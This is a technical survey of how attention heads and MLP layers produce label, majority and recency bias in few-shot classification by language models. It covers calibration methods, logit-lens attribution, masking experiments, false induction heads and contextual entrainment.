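# Attention heads and MLP components that produce label and recency bias in few-shot prediction

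## Few-shot prediction, its biases, and how a prediction splits into components

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) People can use such a model as a classifier without training it any further: they write a few solved cases into the text and leave the last case open. Researchers call this few-shot classification. It is one form of in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from its prompt alone. A classifier of film reviews can be as short as this:

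```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

Each of the first two lines is a demonstration, an input followed by its label word. "Amazing." is the query, the input whose label the model must predict. The prediction is whichever of "Positive" and "Negative" has the higher probability at the end of the prompt.

That comparison comes down to one number. The model first gives every word a score, its logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The total is the same for both label words, so it cancels when one divides their probabilities:

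$$\text{label log-odds} = \text{logit}(\text{Positive}) - \text{logit}(\text{Negative}) = \log \frac{P(\text{Positive})}{P(\text{Negative})}$$

The prediction is "Positive" when the number is above zero and "Negative" when it is below zero. The other lines of the prompt and the choice of label words also change this number, although ideally only the review would.

### The three biases

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) is the classic study showing that the order of demonstrations can change few-shot accuracy. It tested GPT-2 and three sizes of GPT-3. The models and their scores are now dated, but researchers still copy the design. The main test used SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, about half of them positive and half negative. Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four demonstrations and ran the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each set in every possible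 order. Reordering the same four demonstrations could change accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

To find out why, they varied the mix and order of the labels and counted how often the model answered "Positive". The model strongly favored whichever label occurred most often among the demonstrations, a tendency called majority label bias. Predictions were also skewed when the labels were balanced. After two positive demonstrations followed by two negative ones, the model strongly preferred "Negative". This is recency bias, the tendency to predict the label of the last demonstrations. It can outweigh majority label bias. With three positive demonstrations followed by one negative, nearly 90% of the predictions were "Negative".

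Both effects also occur without a fixed set of classes. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, the same model repeated one of the four answers in its prompt 50.2% of the time, although one of those answers was correct only 24.7% of the time. The excess grew towards the end of the prompt, from 8.5 percentage points for the first demonstration's answer to 16.1 for the fourth.

The remaining bias, the label prior, is the model's preference for a label word when the prompt contains no demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues called it common token bias because they attributed it to how often words occur in the training text. On DBPedia, a balanced task with 14 topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and the frequency of a label word on the web correlated with how often the model chose it (r = 0.67).

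These biases persist in newer models, though the details have changed. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six open models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that were all labeled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or lower in every model, compared with 51 to 86% with balanced labels. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and nothing right when all eight were. The all-"cat" result may not be a bias, since a prompt that shows only one answer is decent evidence that the answer is always the same, but this explanation fits the seven-to-one result less well. For milder imbalance, the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) records a weaker majority effect in larger and instruction-tuned models, in a test with four SST-2 demonstrations. *BiasICL* (2025) reports that in models that read medical images,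 positive diagnoses rise almost linearly with the share of positive demonstrations. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), on the detection of illicit promotion, reports a recency effect in which false-positive rates swing with the label nearest the query.

The biases also seem to add to one another. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to judge, with a "Yes" or "No", whether a generated answer matches a reference answer. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers in one dataset. The judge accepted 86.0% when three of its four demonstrations were "Yes", but 58.0% when three were "No", so the "No" skew had no visible effect. They attribute this to the judge's existing lean towards "Yes", which a "No"-heavy prompt has to cancel before its own effect can show. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because each skew was tested with only one set of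 demonstrations, and the "Yes"-heavy set also had a different mix of question types. A comparison using single demonstrations, which partly avoids the problem, pointed the same way.

The label prior has held up best of the proposed biases, but its original explanation, word frequency, has held up poorly. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested 20 pairs of label words on two ordinary language models and three diffusion models, which fill in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. All prompts with an even number of demonstrations had equal numbers of both labels. With eight alternating demonstrations labelled "positive" and "negative", Llama-3-8B answered "positive" to 91% of the queries and Qwen3.5-9B to 88%. Neither majority nor recency bias can explain this, because the labels were balanced and the last demonstration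 was negative. Across the five models, in 33 of 45 cases with one-sided answers, the log-odds without demonstrations had already favoured the same label. Among pairs where one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, word frequency predicted the favoured label in 7 of 14 cases, which is no better than chance, though the sample is small. The prior is a property of the trained model, so it has to be measured on that model rather than inferred from word frequency.

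Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, proposed a tidier scheme that many later papers use. Vanilla-label bias is the label prior. Context-label bias comes from the demonstrations and the template, and includes the majority and recency effects. They added domain-label bias, which comes from the vocabulary of the texts to be classified. GPT-J favored neither "neutral" nor "hate" when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when the random words came from a set of tweets collected for hate-speech detection. Such word associations from pretraining also make predictions sensitive to the prompt. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) argues that causal attention, which lets a token draw only on the tokens before it, is another source of this sensitivity in multiple-choice questions.

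### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues noticed that the biases mostly shift all predictions in the same direction. For one prompt that leaned towards "Positive", requiring a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5 before answering "Positive" would have brought accuracy to 94%. Finding that threshold takes labelled data, which a few-shot user does not have, so Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift from a query with no content. In their film-review prompt above, they replaced "Amazing." with "N/A". GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, whereas a fair classifier would give it 50%.

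Contextual calibration divides this preference out. Let $\hat p$ be the probabilities of the label words for the real query, rescaled to sum to one, and $\hat p_{cf}$ the same for the content-free query. The corrected scores are

$$\hat q = \text{softmax}(W \hat p + b), \qquad W = \text{diag}(\hat p_{cf})^{-1}, \qquad b = 0$$

The matrix $W$ divides each label's probability by the probability it got for "N/A", and the label with the largest quotient wins. For two labels it is easier to think in log-odds, where the division becomes a subtraction: one takes the label log-odds of the query and subtracts those of "N/A". In the example the correction is log(0.618/0.382), or about 0.48, and a review now needs more than 61.8% to count as positive. (In their experiments they averaged over three content-free inputs, one of them an empty string.)

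Zhao and colleagues report that this method, which takes a few lines of code, raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's mean accuracy with four SST-2 demonstrations from 59.1% to 79.9%. The 175-billion-parameter model was already at 93.6% on that task and rose only to 94.3%, but it gained up to 30 points on other tasks.

A weakness of contextual calibration is that the content-free query may introduce its own bias. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" tilted sentiment predictions towards the positive class. The query also captures none of the domain-label bias. On three Twitter tasks without demonstrations, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's average macro-F1, which averages performance over the classes, from 56.0 to 30.9. Fei and colleagues replaced "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, averaged the label probabilities over 20 such inputs, and divided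 by that average instead. This method scored 65.9.

Results were similar for Guo and Yuan's newer models. Of 45 conditions in which a model gave nearly everyone the same label, contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average log-odds over a batch of queries, restored balance in all 45 and accuracy in 36. A single constant offset therefore accounted for the imbalance each time, which makes batch calibration an excellent diagnostic. As a remedy, it requires a batch of queries, and the test batches here had equal numbers of both classes, which a user can't count on. Both kinds of calibration work on the output and don't show where inside the model the offset arises, so researchers mask individual components to try to locate it.

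### The residual stream as a sum

Almost all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain two kinds of parts. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward networks) process each position separately. At every token position, the model carries a running vector called the residual stream. Each head and each MLP layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, which makes it possible to split a prediction among these parts. This view of transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

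At the last position of the prompt, where the label will appear, the final residual stream is therefore

$$x = e + \sum_{l,h} a^{l,h} + \sum_{l} m^{l}$$

where $e$ is the vector for the last token itself, $a^{l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m^l$ the output of the MLP layer. Both kinds of output are sums in turn, as Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, set out for their work on label bias. For a head,

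$$a^{l,h} = \sum_j \alpha_j^{l,h} \, u_j^{l,h}, \qquad u_j^{l,h} = x_j^{l} W_V^{l,h} W_O^{l,h}$$

Here $j$ runs over the positions in the prompt and $x_j^l$ is the residual stream that layer $l$ receives at position $j$. Two learned matrices turn it into the value-output vector $u_j$, which is what the head would write if it attended to position $j$ alone. The attention weights $\alpha_j$ are positive and sum to one. They depend on how well a query vector, computed at the last position, matches a key vector computed at position $j$. (The query vector has nothing to do with the query in the prompt, apart from the unlucky name.)

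For an MLP layer,

$$m^{l} = \sum_i c_i^{l} \, v_i^{l}$$

Each neuron $i$ computes an activation $c_i$ from the residual stream at its own position, and the activation scales one MLP vector $v_i$, a row of the layer's output matrix. The vector is the same for every prompt and only its activation varies, so training can give it a label bias, for example towards "Positive". An attention head instead computes its value-output vectors from the tokens in the prompt, so it can pass on any label word that appears there, even an invented one.

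The best-known of these copying heads is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. When the text so far has the form [A][B]…[A], the head attends back to [B], the token that followed [A] last time, and raises the logit of [B]. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head writes into each position which token came just before it, so the position of [B] contains information about [A]. The induction head then attends to positions where that preceding token matches the current token, and copies the token at those positions.

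In the film-review prompt, the current token is the colon after "Sentiment", which has two earlier matches, one followed by "Negative" and the other by "Positive". A literal induction head would raise both label words in proportion to the attention each gets, regardless of the review. Such a head could bias the prediction if one label appears more often or if the head attends more to late positions. Experiments are needed to tell whether real models work this way. Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models and saw in-context learning drop sharply, but for large models with MLP layers their evidence was mainly correlational. They also suspected that many of these heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones, which would let the review affect the prediction.

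### Reading and removing a component

The logit lens can show how a component affects the label words. The model computes its final logits by multiplying the last residual stream by an output matrix with one vector per word. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from inside the model to show which words that vector favours. Applying it to the residual stream after each layer shows how a prediction develops. Guo and Yuan found that in Llama-3 the label log-odds stay near zero through the middle layers and emerge only in the last few. Applying it to the output of a single head or MLP shows that component's direct contribution to each label word's logit, which is called direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also splits a head's contribution by the position it attended to, which the sum over $j$ above makes possible.

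The logit lens assumes that inner vectors use the same coordinates as the final one. This assumption is unreliable in early layers, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

Masking tests a component's causal effect by setting its output to zero, running the model again and observing how the predictions change. A common variant substitutes the component's average output, because later layers may depend on that average. The choice of replacement can change the result. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, kept 67 heads they had identified in Qwen3-4B and replaced the outputs of all other heads at the last position. When the averages came from ordinary text, the chosen heads did no better than random ones. When the averages came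 from similar prompts with the same label words, the test could distinguish good sets of heads from bad ones.

Suppose now that the query in the film-review prompt is "Tedious." and that only three components affect the label words, with invented numbers. One head attends to the review and adds −0.7 to the label log-odds, correctly favoring "Negative". Another head attends to the label words, especially the last one. It puts 0.75 of its attention on "Positive", whose value-output vector contributes +1.6 at full attention, and 0.25 on "Negative", whose vector contributes −1.6, so the head adds 0.75 × 1.6 − 0.25 × 1.6 = +0.8. An MLP vector that contributes +0.4 per unit of activation has an activation of 0.5, so it adds +0.2. The sum is +0.3, and the model answers "Positive".

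| Component | Contribution | Log-odds after masking it | Prediction after masking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head that reads the review | −0.7 | +1.0 | Positive |
| Head that favours the last label | +0.8 | −0.5 | Negative |
| MLP vector | +0.2 | +0.1 | Positive |

The second head and the MLP vector both push toward the wrong label, but only the head determines the outcome. Because of the head's recency bias, swapping the two demonstrations changes its contribution to −0.8, the total falls to −1.3, and the model labels the same review "Negative".

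### What the sum leaves out

Real models complicate this arithmetic in two places. Before the output matrix, a transformer rescales the final residual stream to a standard size. Gao and Gao write the result for models that divide by the root mean square $\rho$ of the stream's entries:

$$\text{label log-odds} = \frac{1}{\rho}\left( w \cdot e + \sum_{l,h} w \cdot a^{l,h} + \sum_l w \cdot m^l \right)$$

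The vector $w$ is the difference between the two label words' output vectors, with the fixed gains of the normalisation folded in. On intact prompts the formula is exact, and the two authors used it to check their measurements, which agreed with Qwen3-4B's log-odds to within 0.045 on average. But $\rho$ depends on every component, so removing one slightly changes the contributions of all the others. This can't flip the sign of a given sum, since $\rho$ is positive, but it means a component's share before masking only approximates the change after masking. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes the approximation explicit. Its score for a head treats the normalisation as linear around the actual residual stream, then leaves out even that linear correction.

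The bigger omission is a component's effect through later layers. A head in the middle of the network may write something that has little direct effect on the label words but that later heads and MLP layers turn into logits, and the formula attributes those logits to the later components. Gao and Gao measured how much this matters for twenty heads in Qwen3-4B that collect label words from the demonstrations. They ran the model on a prompt and on a twin prompt that called for the other label, then replaced the twenty heads' outputs at the last position in the original run with those from the twin. With rare words as labels, this moved the log-odds by 1.08 towards the other label, out of a full difference of 1.80 between the prompts. When they froze the inputs to the heads and MLP layers of the last six layers, so that those could not respond, the shift was only 0.39, which means nearly two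 thirds of the twenty heads' effect on the prediction went through later components.

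## Attention heads that copy labels and words already in the prompt

An attention head can produce a wrong label by copying it from a demonstration. Copying is often useful, since "Negative" is a good guess if the query resembles an earlier review labelled "Negative". It causes errors when the earlier label is wrong, or when a head copies a word only because it appears in the prompt. Researchers have tested the first case with deliberately mislabelled demonstrations and the second with irrelevant text placed before a question.

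### False demonstrations

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models up to 40 demonstrations from each of 14 classification datasets. They compared prompts with correct labels to prompts with rotated labels, in which, for example, every world news article was labeled "Sports" and every sports article "Business". With 40 demonstrations, rotating the labels lowered the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by 28 percentage points. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, and making half the labels wrong lowered it by 12.

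A model might lose accuracy because it copies the wrong labels or because the demonstrations merely disrupt its predictions. On the nine datasets with more than two labels, GPT-J predicted the rotated label about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as after none, which suggests copying.

Unlike the biases described so far, this failure depends on the content of the query. Halawi and colleagues used a calibrated accuracy, which in a two-class task counts an answer as correct if the correct label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. A constant lean towards one label, such as the label prior, therefore does not affect the score. Majority and recency biases should affect both versions of the prompt about equally, because the rotation changes which inputs the labels belong to but not how balanced the labels are.

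Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer to see where in the model the error arises. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and incorrect demonstrations. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct demonstrations and fell with incorrect ones, so on all but one dataset, reading the answer after layer 16 was more accurate than running the whole model. They call this overthinking, and found it in all 11 models, including Llama-2-7B and three instruction-tuned ones, though it depends somewhat on the wording of the prompt. Of 15 prompt formats for SST-2, ten showed the rise and fall, four did not, and one gave poor accuracy regardless of the labels.

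The ordinary meaning of "Positive" affects the prediction midway through the model, and later layers override it. Halawi and colleagues tested this by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Because the labels are rotated consistently, the model could simply be learning that "Negative" is the new name for good reviews. In that case, the intermediate layers should behave the same with words and letters. But with false labels, those layers got above-chance accuracy on the real words and not on the letters.

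### Late heads against late MLPs

To find which part of the late layers does the overriding, Halawi and colleagues masked all late attention heads, all late MLP layers, or both, and measured accuracy with rotated labels. "Late" means after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX.

| Model | Nothing masked | Late heads masked | Late MLPs masked | Both masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
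| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, masking the late heads recovered as much accuracy as masking the entire layers, while masking the MLPs recovered almost none. With correct demonstrations, masking the late heads lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.5%. GPT2-XL shows a weaker version of the same pattern. In GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, no kind of masking changed average accuracy by as much as one standard error (about 1.5 points), so the evidence that late heads are responsible for the lost accuracy comes mostly from GPT-J. These results also don't rule out a role for MLPs in general, since other studies trace some copying to individual MLP neurons.

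### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues suspected a particular kind of late head, which they call a false induction head. It has three properties. It attends to the labels of the demonstrations (label-attending), and specifically to labels that follow inputs of the same class as the query (class-sensitive). It also raises the logits of the labels it attends to (label-promoting). A single number, the prefix-matching score, covers the first two:

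$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{same class}} \alpha_i^h \;-\; \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{i\,:\,\text{other class}} \alpha_i^h$$

Here $\alpha_i^h$ is the attention from head $h$ to the label of demonstration $i$, and $C$ is the number of labels. "Same class" refers to the true class of the input, regardless of its label in the prompt. With three labels, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on labels after inputs of the query's class, and a total of 0.2 on the other labels, scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that spreads 0.9 evenly over a balanced set of labels scores 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0.

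That zero matters for the question of label bias. Heads that attend to all labels alike, or always to the last one, could cause majority or recency bias, but both kinds average zero on this score, the latter because the last demonstration shares the query's class only a third of the time. The prefix-matching score therefore picks out heads that match inputs by content and misses these. (It would also miss heads that specialise in one particular label.)

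Halawi and colleagues computed the score on a toy task in which the model sorts things like "beet" and "hockey" into plants, sports and animals. Scores were low in the early layers and rose around the layers where accuracy with correct demonstrations diverges from accuracy with incorrect ones. They then masked GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, and ran it on the 14 real datasets. The accuracy gap between correct and incorrect demonstrations shrank by 38.9% on average, while accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by only 1.3 points. The result is more convincing because they chose the heads without using these datasets.

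When half the labels were wrong, masking the selected heads closed 15.1% of the gap on average, whereas masking five random heads widened it by 16.5%. With random labels, masking the selected heads closed 31.5% of the gap, and masking random heads widened it by 18.7%. The effect varied a lot across datasets. With half the labels wrong, masking the selected heads closed 46.6% of the gap on AGNews, a news-topic dataset, but widened it by 19.7% on SICK, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

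To check the third property, they applied the logit lens to the heads' outputs on the toy task. The five heads raised the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than the logit of the correct label. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

About three fifths of the gap remained after masking. On the toy task, masking up to 75 heads instead of five helped further, so other heads probably contribute too. Halawi and colleagues also point out that masking with zeros instead of average outputs may have harmed the model, which would make the selected heads look less important than they are.

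These results come from old models. The newest in the study was Llama-2-7B, and the five-head test used only GPT-J, which dates from 2021. A later study of how models learn an altered form of addition from examples, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), also examines false demonstrations. It identifies two further groups of heads that are involved, including heads that record the preceding token. It warns against masking false induction heads to make a model more truthful, because heads of this kind contribute to useful tasks such as deciphering a code or adding in base 8. The warning fits the mechanism, since a head that copies the label of a similar example does so whether the label is true or false. Removing induction heads more widely causes damage, which is a problem for several of the proposed fixes.

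### Any word that has appeared

The most detailed work on newer models concerns a cruder kind of copying, which needs no match between the query and a demonstration. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) describe contextual entrainment, in which any word that has appeared in the prompt becomes more likely as the next word, even if it is irrelevant. They gave models questions such as "Greece is located on the continent of", preceded by a related fact ("Japan is in Asia."), an unrelated fact, or a single random word such as "Promotion".

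In Llama-3.1-8B, putting a random word in front of the question raised that word's logit from 3.2 to 7.2 on average, which multiplies its odds against an unaffected word by about 55. Unrelated facts raised the logit of their answer word by 4.9, and related facts by 4.1. The effect was significant in all five models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-2-13B. It doesn't depend on meaning, since nothing links "Promotion" to Greece, but meaning does change its size. False statements such as "Japan is in Africa" had a larger effect than true ones. A literal induction head can't explain the random-word result, because it has no earlier match to copy from.

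The increase rarely determines the answer to such a question. Even after a random word, the correct answer had an average logit of 15.5, far above 7.2. Label words in a classification prompt usually have much closer logits, so a smaller increase could change the prediction. But every label word appears in a balanced prompt, and equal gains cancel in the label log-odds. Entrainment would bias the prediction if one label were missing, or if a word that occurs three times gained more than a word that occurs once. It could explain majority label bias only in the second case, which Niu and colleagues did not test because they put only one fact or word before each question.

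### Finding the heads with a learned mask

Halawi and colleagues chose heads by where they attend. Niu and colleagues instead let an optimiser choose, because heads interact and testing them one at a time can miss a group that only works together. Each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B gets a switch and a trainable number that sets how likely the switch is to be off. In each training step, the method draws a setting for all switches, runs the model with the chosen heads masked, and adjusts the numbers to reduce a loss of this form:

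$$\mathcal{L} = \big(\text{logit}(\text{distracting word}) - \text{logit}(\text{correct word})\big) + \frac{\lambda}{1024} \sum_{h} p_h$$

The first term rewards masks that favour the correct word over the distracting one. The second term keeps the number of masked heads small, where $p_h$ is the probability that head $h$ is off. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The model's own weights stay fixed.

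For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. Across 15 types of fact, which Niu and colleagues call relations, it selected between 30 and 110. On held-out questions about capitals, a distracting capital ranked about 1,757th among the model's possible next words when the prompt contained only the question. Adding a sentence that mentioned the distracting capital raised its average rank to 37.5, and masking the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290th. The correct capital ranked first in every condition, so the distraction did not change the answers here, even without the mask.

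Masking the heads seems to do more than restore the model's behaviour without the distracting sentence, which is how Niu and colleagues describe it. The correct capital's logit exceeded the distracting one's by 10.8 without the sentence, by 7.7 with it, and by 13.2 with the sentence and the heads masked. For the inside colour of fruits, masking increased the lead from 1.0 to 11.2, compared with an average of about 2.4 without any distracting sentence. This is expected because the loss keeps rewarding a wider lead after the effect of the context is gone. Finding a mask that suppresses a word is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the masked heads caused the word's rise.

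Masking the 36 heads had small side effects on most measures. The model did between 0.2 and 3 percentage points worse on few-shot spelling correction and translation. Accuracy on other relations changed more when only the top answer was counted, falling from 72.0% to 54.5% for the country of a landmark and rising from 37.0% to 60.3% for the language of a country. Niu and colleagues consider this measure too unstable to use because several answers can be right (apples can be red or green). They instead report whether the correct word is among the top three or ten, although only the top answer matters for a classifier.

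### One set of heads or many

Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the task because each relation yielded a different set, but their own checks make that doubtful. When they repeated the search for capitals five times, it returned between 60 and 96 heads, and any two runs shared only 32 to 55% of their combined heads. That overlap is far above the 3 to 5% expected by chance, but it means that the sets can differ even for the same relation. Turning off the heads found for capitals also reduced entrainment in all 14 other relations. For largest cities, this worked almost as well as turning off the relation's own heads, but for company headquarters it worked much less well.

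Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this question on Llama-3.1-8B with 19 types of relation. Their prompts have the form "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", in effect a few-shot prompt with one demonstration. The error they look for is "Tokyo", copied from the demonstration. They kept the prompts in which the first sentence clearly weakened the model's preference for the correct answer. They then masked sets of 80 heads and measured how much of the loss each set restored, with 1 meaning all of it. Heads from a search over all relations together scored 1.46, slightly more than the 1.40 for heads from a search on the tested relation alone; scores above 1 reflect the same overshooting as before. Heads that the separate searches seldom selected scored 0.08. Heads found for one relation still worked best on that relation,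 so there is some specialisation, but most of the effect comes from a shared set.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, reached a similar view with a different method. They measured how much more probable a whole sentence becomes after it appears in the context, in 26 models from seven families. This effect, entrainment, appeared in all of them and was weaker in larger models. They also changed the training of the mask that switches off heads, so that it stops pushing the model towards the answer it would give without the context once the model favours that answer, and penalised other changes to the output. In the three model families where they searched for heads, switching off 2 to 4% of the heads reduced entrainment without hurting performance. The shared set consisted of heads that at least 8 of 16 relation-specific masks had switched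 off.

A model may use more than one mechanism to copy from a single prompt. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished heads that copy the next token from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. When they disabled the first group in Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer repeat nonsense tokens but still copied lists of English words. Disabling the second group impaired translation but also left English copying intact. Either group could presumably copy a label such as "positive", so masking only one may not stop the model from copying it.

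### A head that over-copies one colour

A copying head can also prefer certain words. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes an example in GPT-2 Medium, a small model by today's standards. Each prompt gives a solved example, then lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Several late heads copy the colour words by attending to them and raising the logit of whichever word they attend to most.

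One of these heads, head 15 in layer 19, is overactive when "brown" is among the colours, and to a lesser extent when "orange" is. It attends to "brown" and promotes it even when another colour is correct. Merullo and colleagues say this causes a large portion of the errors. The head does this even when "brown" appears only in the solved example, which they saw almost no other head do.

This bias resembles a label prior but appears only when "brown" is in the prompt, so measuring the model's preference for the word in an empty prompt would miss it. The head also belongs to the group that copies the correct colour on other questions, so masking it would remove some useful copying along with a source of errors. Merullo and colleagues do not report masking it.

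### When the correct label never appears

Few-shot classification involves more than copying labels, since models sometimes give a correct label that is absent from their demonstrations. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, tested this on six classification datasets with eight demonstrations. Llama-3-8B averaged 77.6% with ordinary demonstrations. When none of the demonstrations had the correct label, it averaged 21.7%, still well above the 7.7% it averaged with no demonstrations. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 71.0%, 14.5% and 1.0%.

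The test is hard because, in a task with two labels, all eight demonstrations carry the wrong one, as in the prompts labelled only "cat", and the model must produce the exact missing word out of its whole vocabulary. Llama-3-8B still gave the right unseen label for 52.8% of the film reviews in one dataset. On a dataset of sentences to be classified as "subjective" or "objective", both Llama models scored zero with or without demonstrations. A model may be capable of the task and still not produce the missing word, so these averages probably understate how much it can do without copying.

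Cho and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to what they call denoising heads. They argue that without demonstrations, the residual stream at the last position contains information about many possible answers, and that denoising heads remove what is irrelevant to the task. For example, the model may continue "Donald Trump, label:" with "President" when the correct answer for the task is "Male". To find these heads, Cho and colleagues first trained a filter that keeps only a few directions of the residual stream, chosen so that the model answers correctly without demonstrations. They then looked for heads that, when masked, reduce the share of the variation in few-shot prompts that lies along these directions. These heads mostly attend to the query, and few of them are among the heads that attend to label words.

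When Cho and colleagues masked the denoising heads in Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy on unseen labels fell from 14.5% to 1.1%. Masking the same number of random heads lowered it to 10.7%. When the correct label was present in the prompt, masking the denoising heads lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 56.5%, so most of it remained. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on unseen labels fell from 21.7% to 7.5%, although they had searched only 7 of the model's 32 layers for these heads.

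## Label-reading heads and the pull of the majority label

When the correct label word appears in the prompt, a few heads in the later layers play a large part in reading it. In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) located such heads in Llama-7B and GPT-J and used them to explain majority label bias. They replaced the real label words with "foo" and "bar" so that the models had to learn each label's meaning from the demonstrations.

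The texts came from five classification datasets: financial news, AGNews, Amazon reviews, hate speech and SST-2. Each prompt took one of two forms:

```
S0: bar   S1: bar   S2: foo   S3: foo   S4:
S0: foo   S1: foo   S2: bar   S3: bar   S4:
```

S0 and S1 belong to one class, and S2, S3 and the query S4 belong to the other, so the correct answer is "foo" in the first form and "bar" in the second. The models were right 87.6% of the time on average. Some of the results are harder to interpret because the last two demonstrations always have the correct label, so a model that only repeated the last label would score 100%.

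### Six heads for each label

Yu and Ananiadou ranked the heads in the later layers in two ways. They set each head to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. They also used the logit lens to measure how much a head's output, added to the input of its layer, raises the log-probability of the predicted label word $b$:

$$S^{l,h} = \log p(b \mid x^l + a^{l,h}) - \log p(b \mid x^l)$$

In each model, six heads for "foo" and six for "bar" ranked in the top ten on both measures. Twelve heads make up 1.2% of the heads in Llama-7B and 2.7% of those in GPT-J. Masking them had these effects on accuracy:

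| Model | Correct label | Nothing masked | "foo" heads masked | "bar" heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | foo | 86.0% | 0.01% | 99.3% |
| Llama-7B | bar | 89.0% | 99.2% | 35.4% |
| GPT-J | foo | 81.4% | 10.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-J | bar | 94.1% | 99.9% | 51.4% |

Masking the six heads that serve the correct label lowers accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, averaged over four cases. This average doesn't cover masking all twelve heads at once. The damage is also less general than the average suggests. Chance is 50% with two labels, yet masking the "foo" heads in Llama-7B cut its accuracy on "foo" prompts to almost zero and raised its accuracy on "bar" prompts to 99.2%, because the model answered "bar" nearly every time. So these heads control the balance between the two labels, which is what matters for label bias. The study reports no comparison with random heads, but general damage would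 not explain why the two groups have opposite effects.

### Which matrices do what

A head's output is a sum of value-output vectors, weighted by attention. Yu and Ananiadou propose that the value and output matrices extract the label word at each position, while the query and key matrices measure how similar the new input is to that label's demonstration, and so determine how much of the label the head passes on. This requires that earlier layers have already copied information about each demonstration to its label position. Yu and Ananiadou compare the query and key matrices to a two-tower model, which encodes two items separately and then scores their similarity.

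The idea came from a toy prompt for GPT-2 Large, "love: bar like: bar eight: foo two: foo one:", which the model continues with "foo". In one head, the logit lens decoded the value-output vectors at the "bar" positions into words like "BAR" and "Barron", and those at the "foo" positions into "foo" and "Foo". The key vectors at the same positions decoded to words related to the inputs. The key after "love" gave "love" and "happiness", and the key after "two" gave "three" and "twelve". The key after "like" was less clear and gave "style" and "oriented".

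Measurements on the larger models are consistent with this. In prompts where "foo" is correct, the "foo" heads of Llama-7B put 0.74 of their attention on "foo" positions and 0.05 on "bar" positions. The label positions accounted for 99.1% of the heads' preference between the two words. When Yu and Ananiadou switched to the other form of prompt, the attention of the "foo" heads to "foo" fell by 22% in Llama-7B and 43% in GPT-J, while the attention of the "bar" heads to "bar" rose by 91% in Llama-7B and 86% in GPT-J. The label preferences of the value-output vectors at these positions shifted toward the old answer, so the change in attention must drive the change in the prediction.

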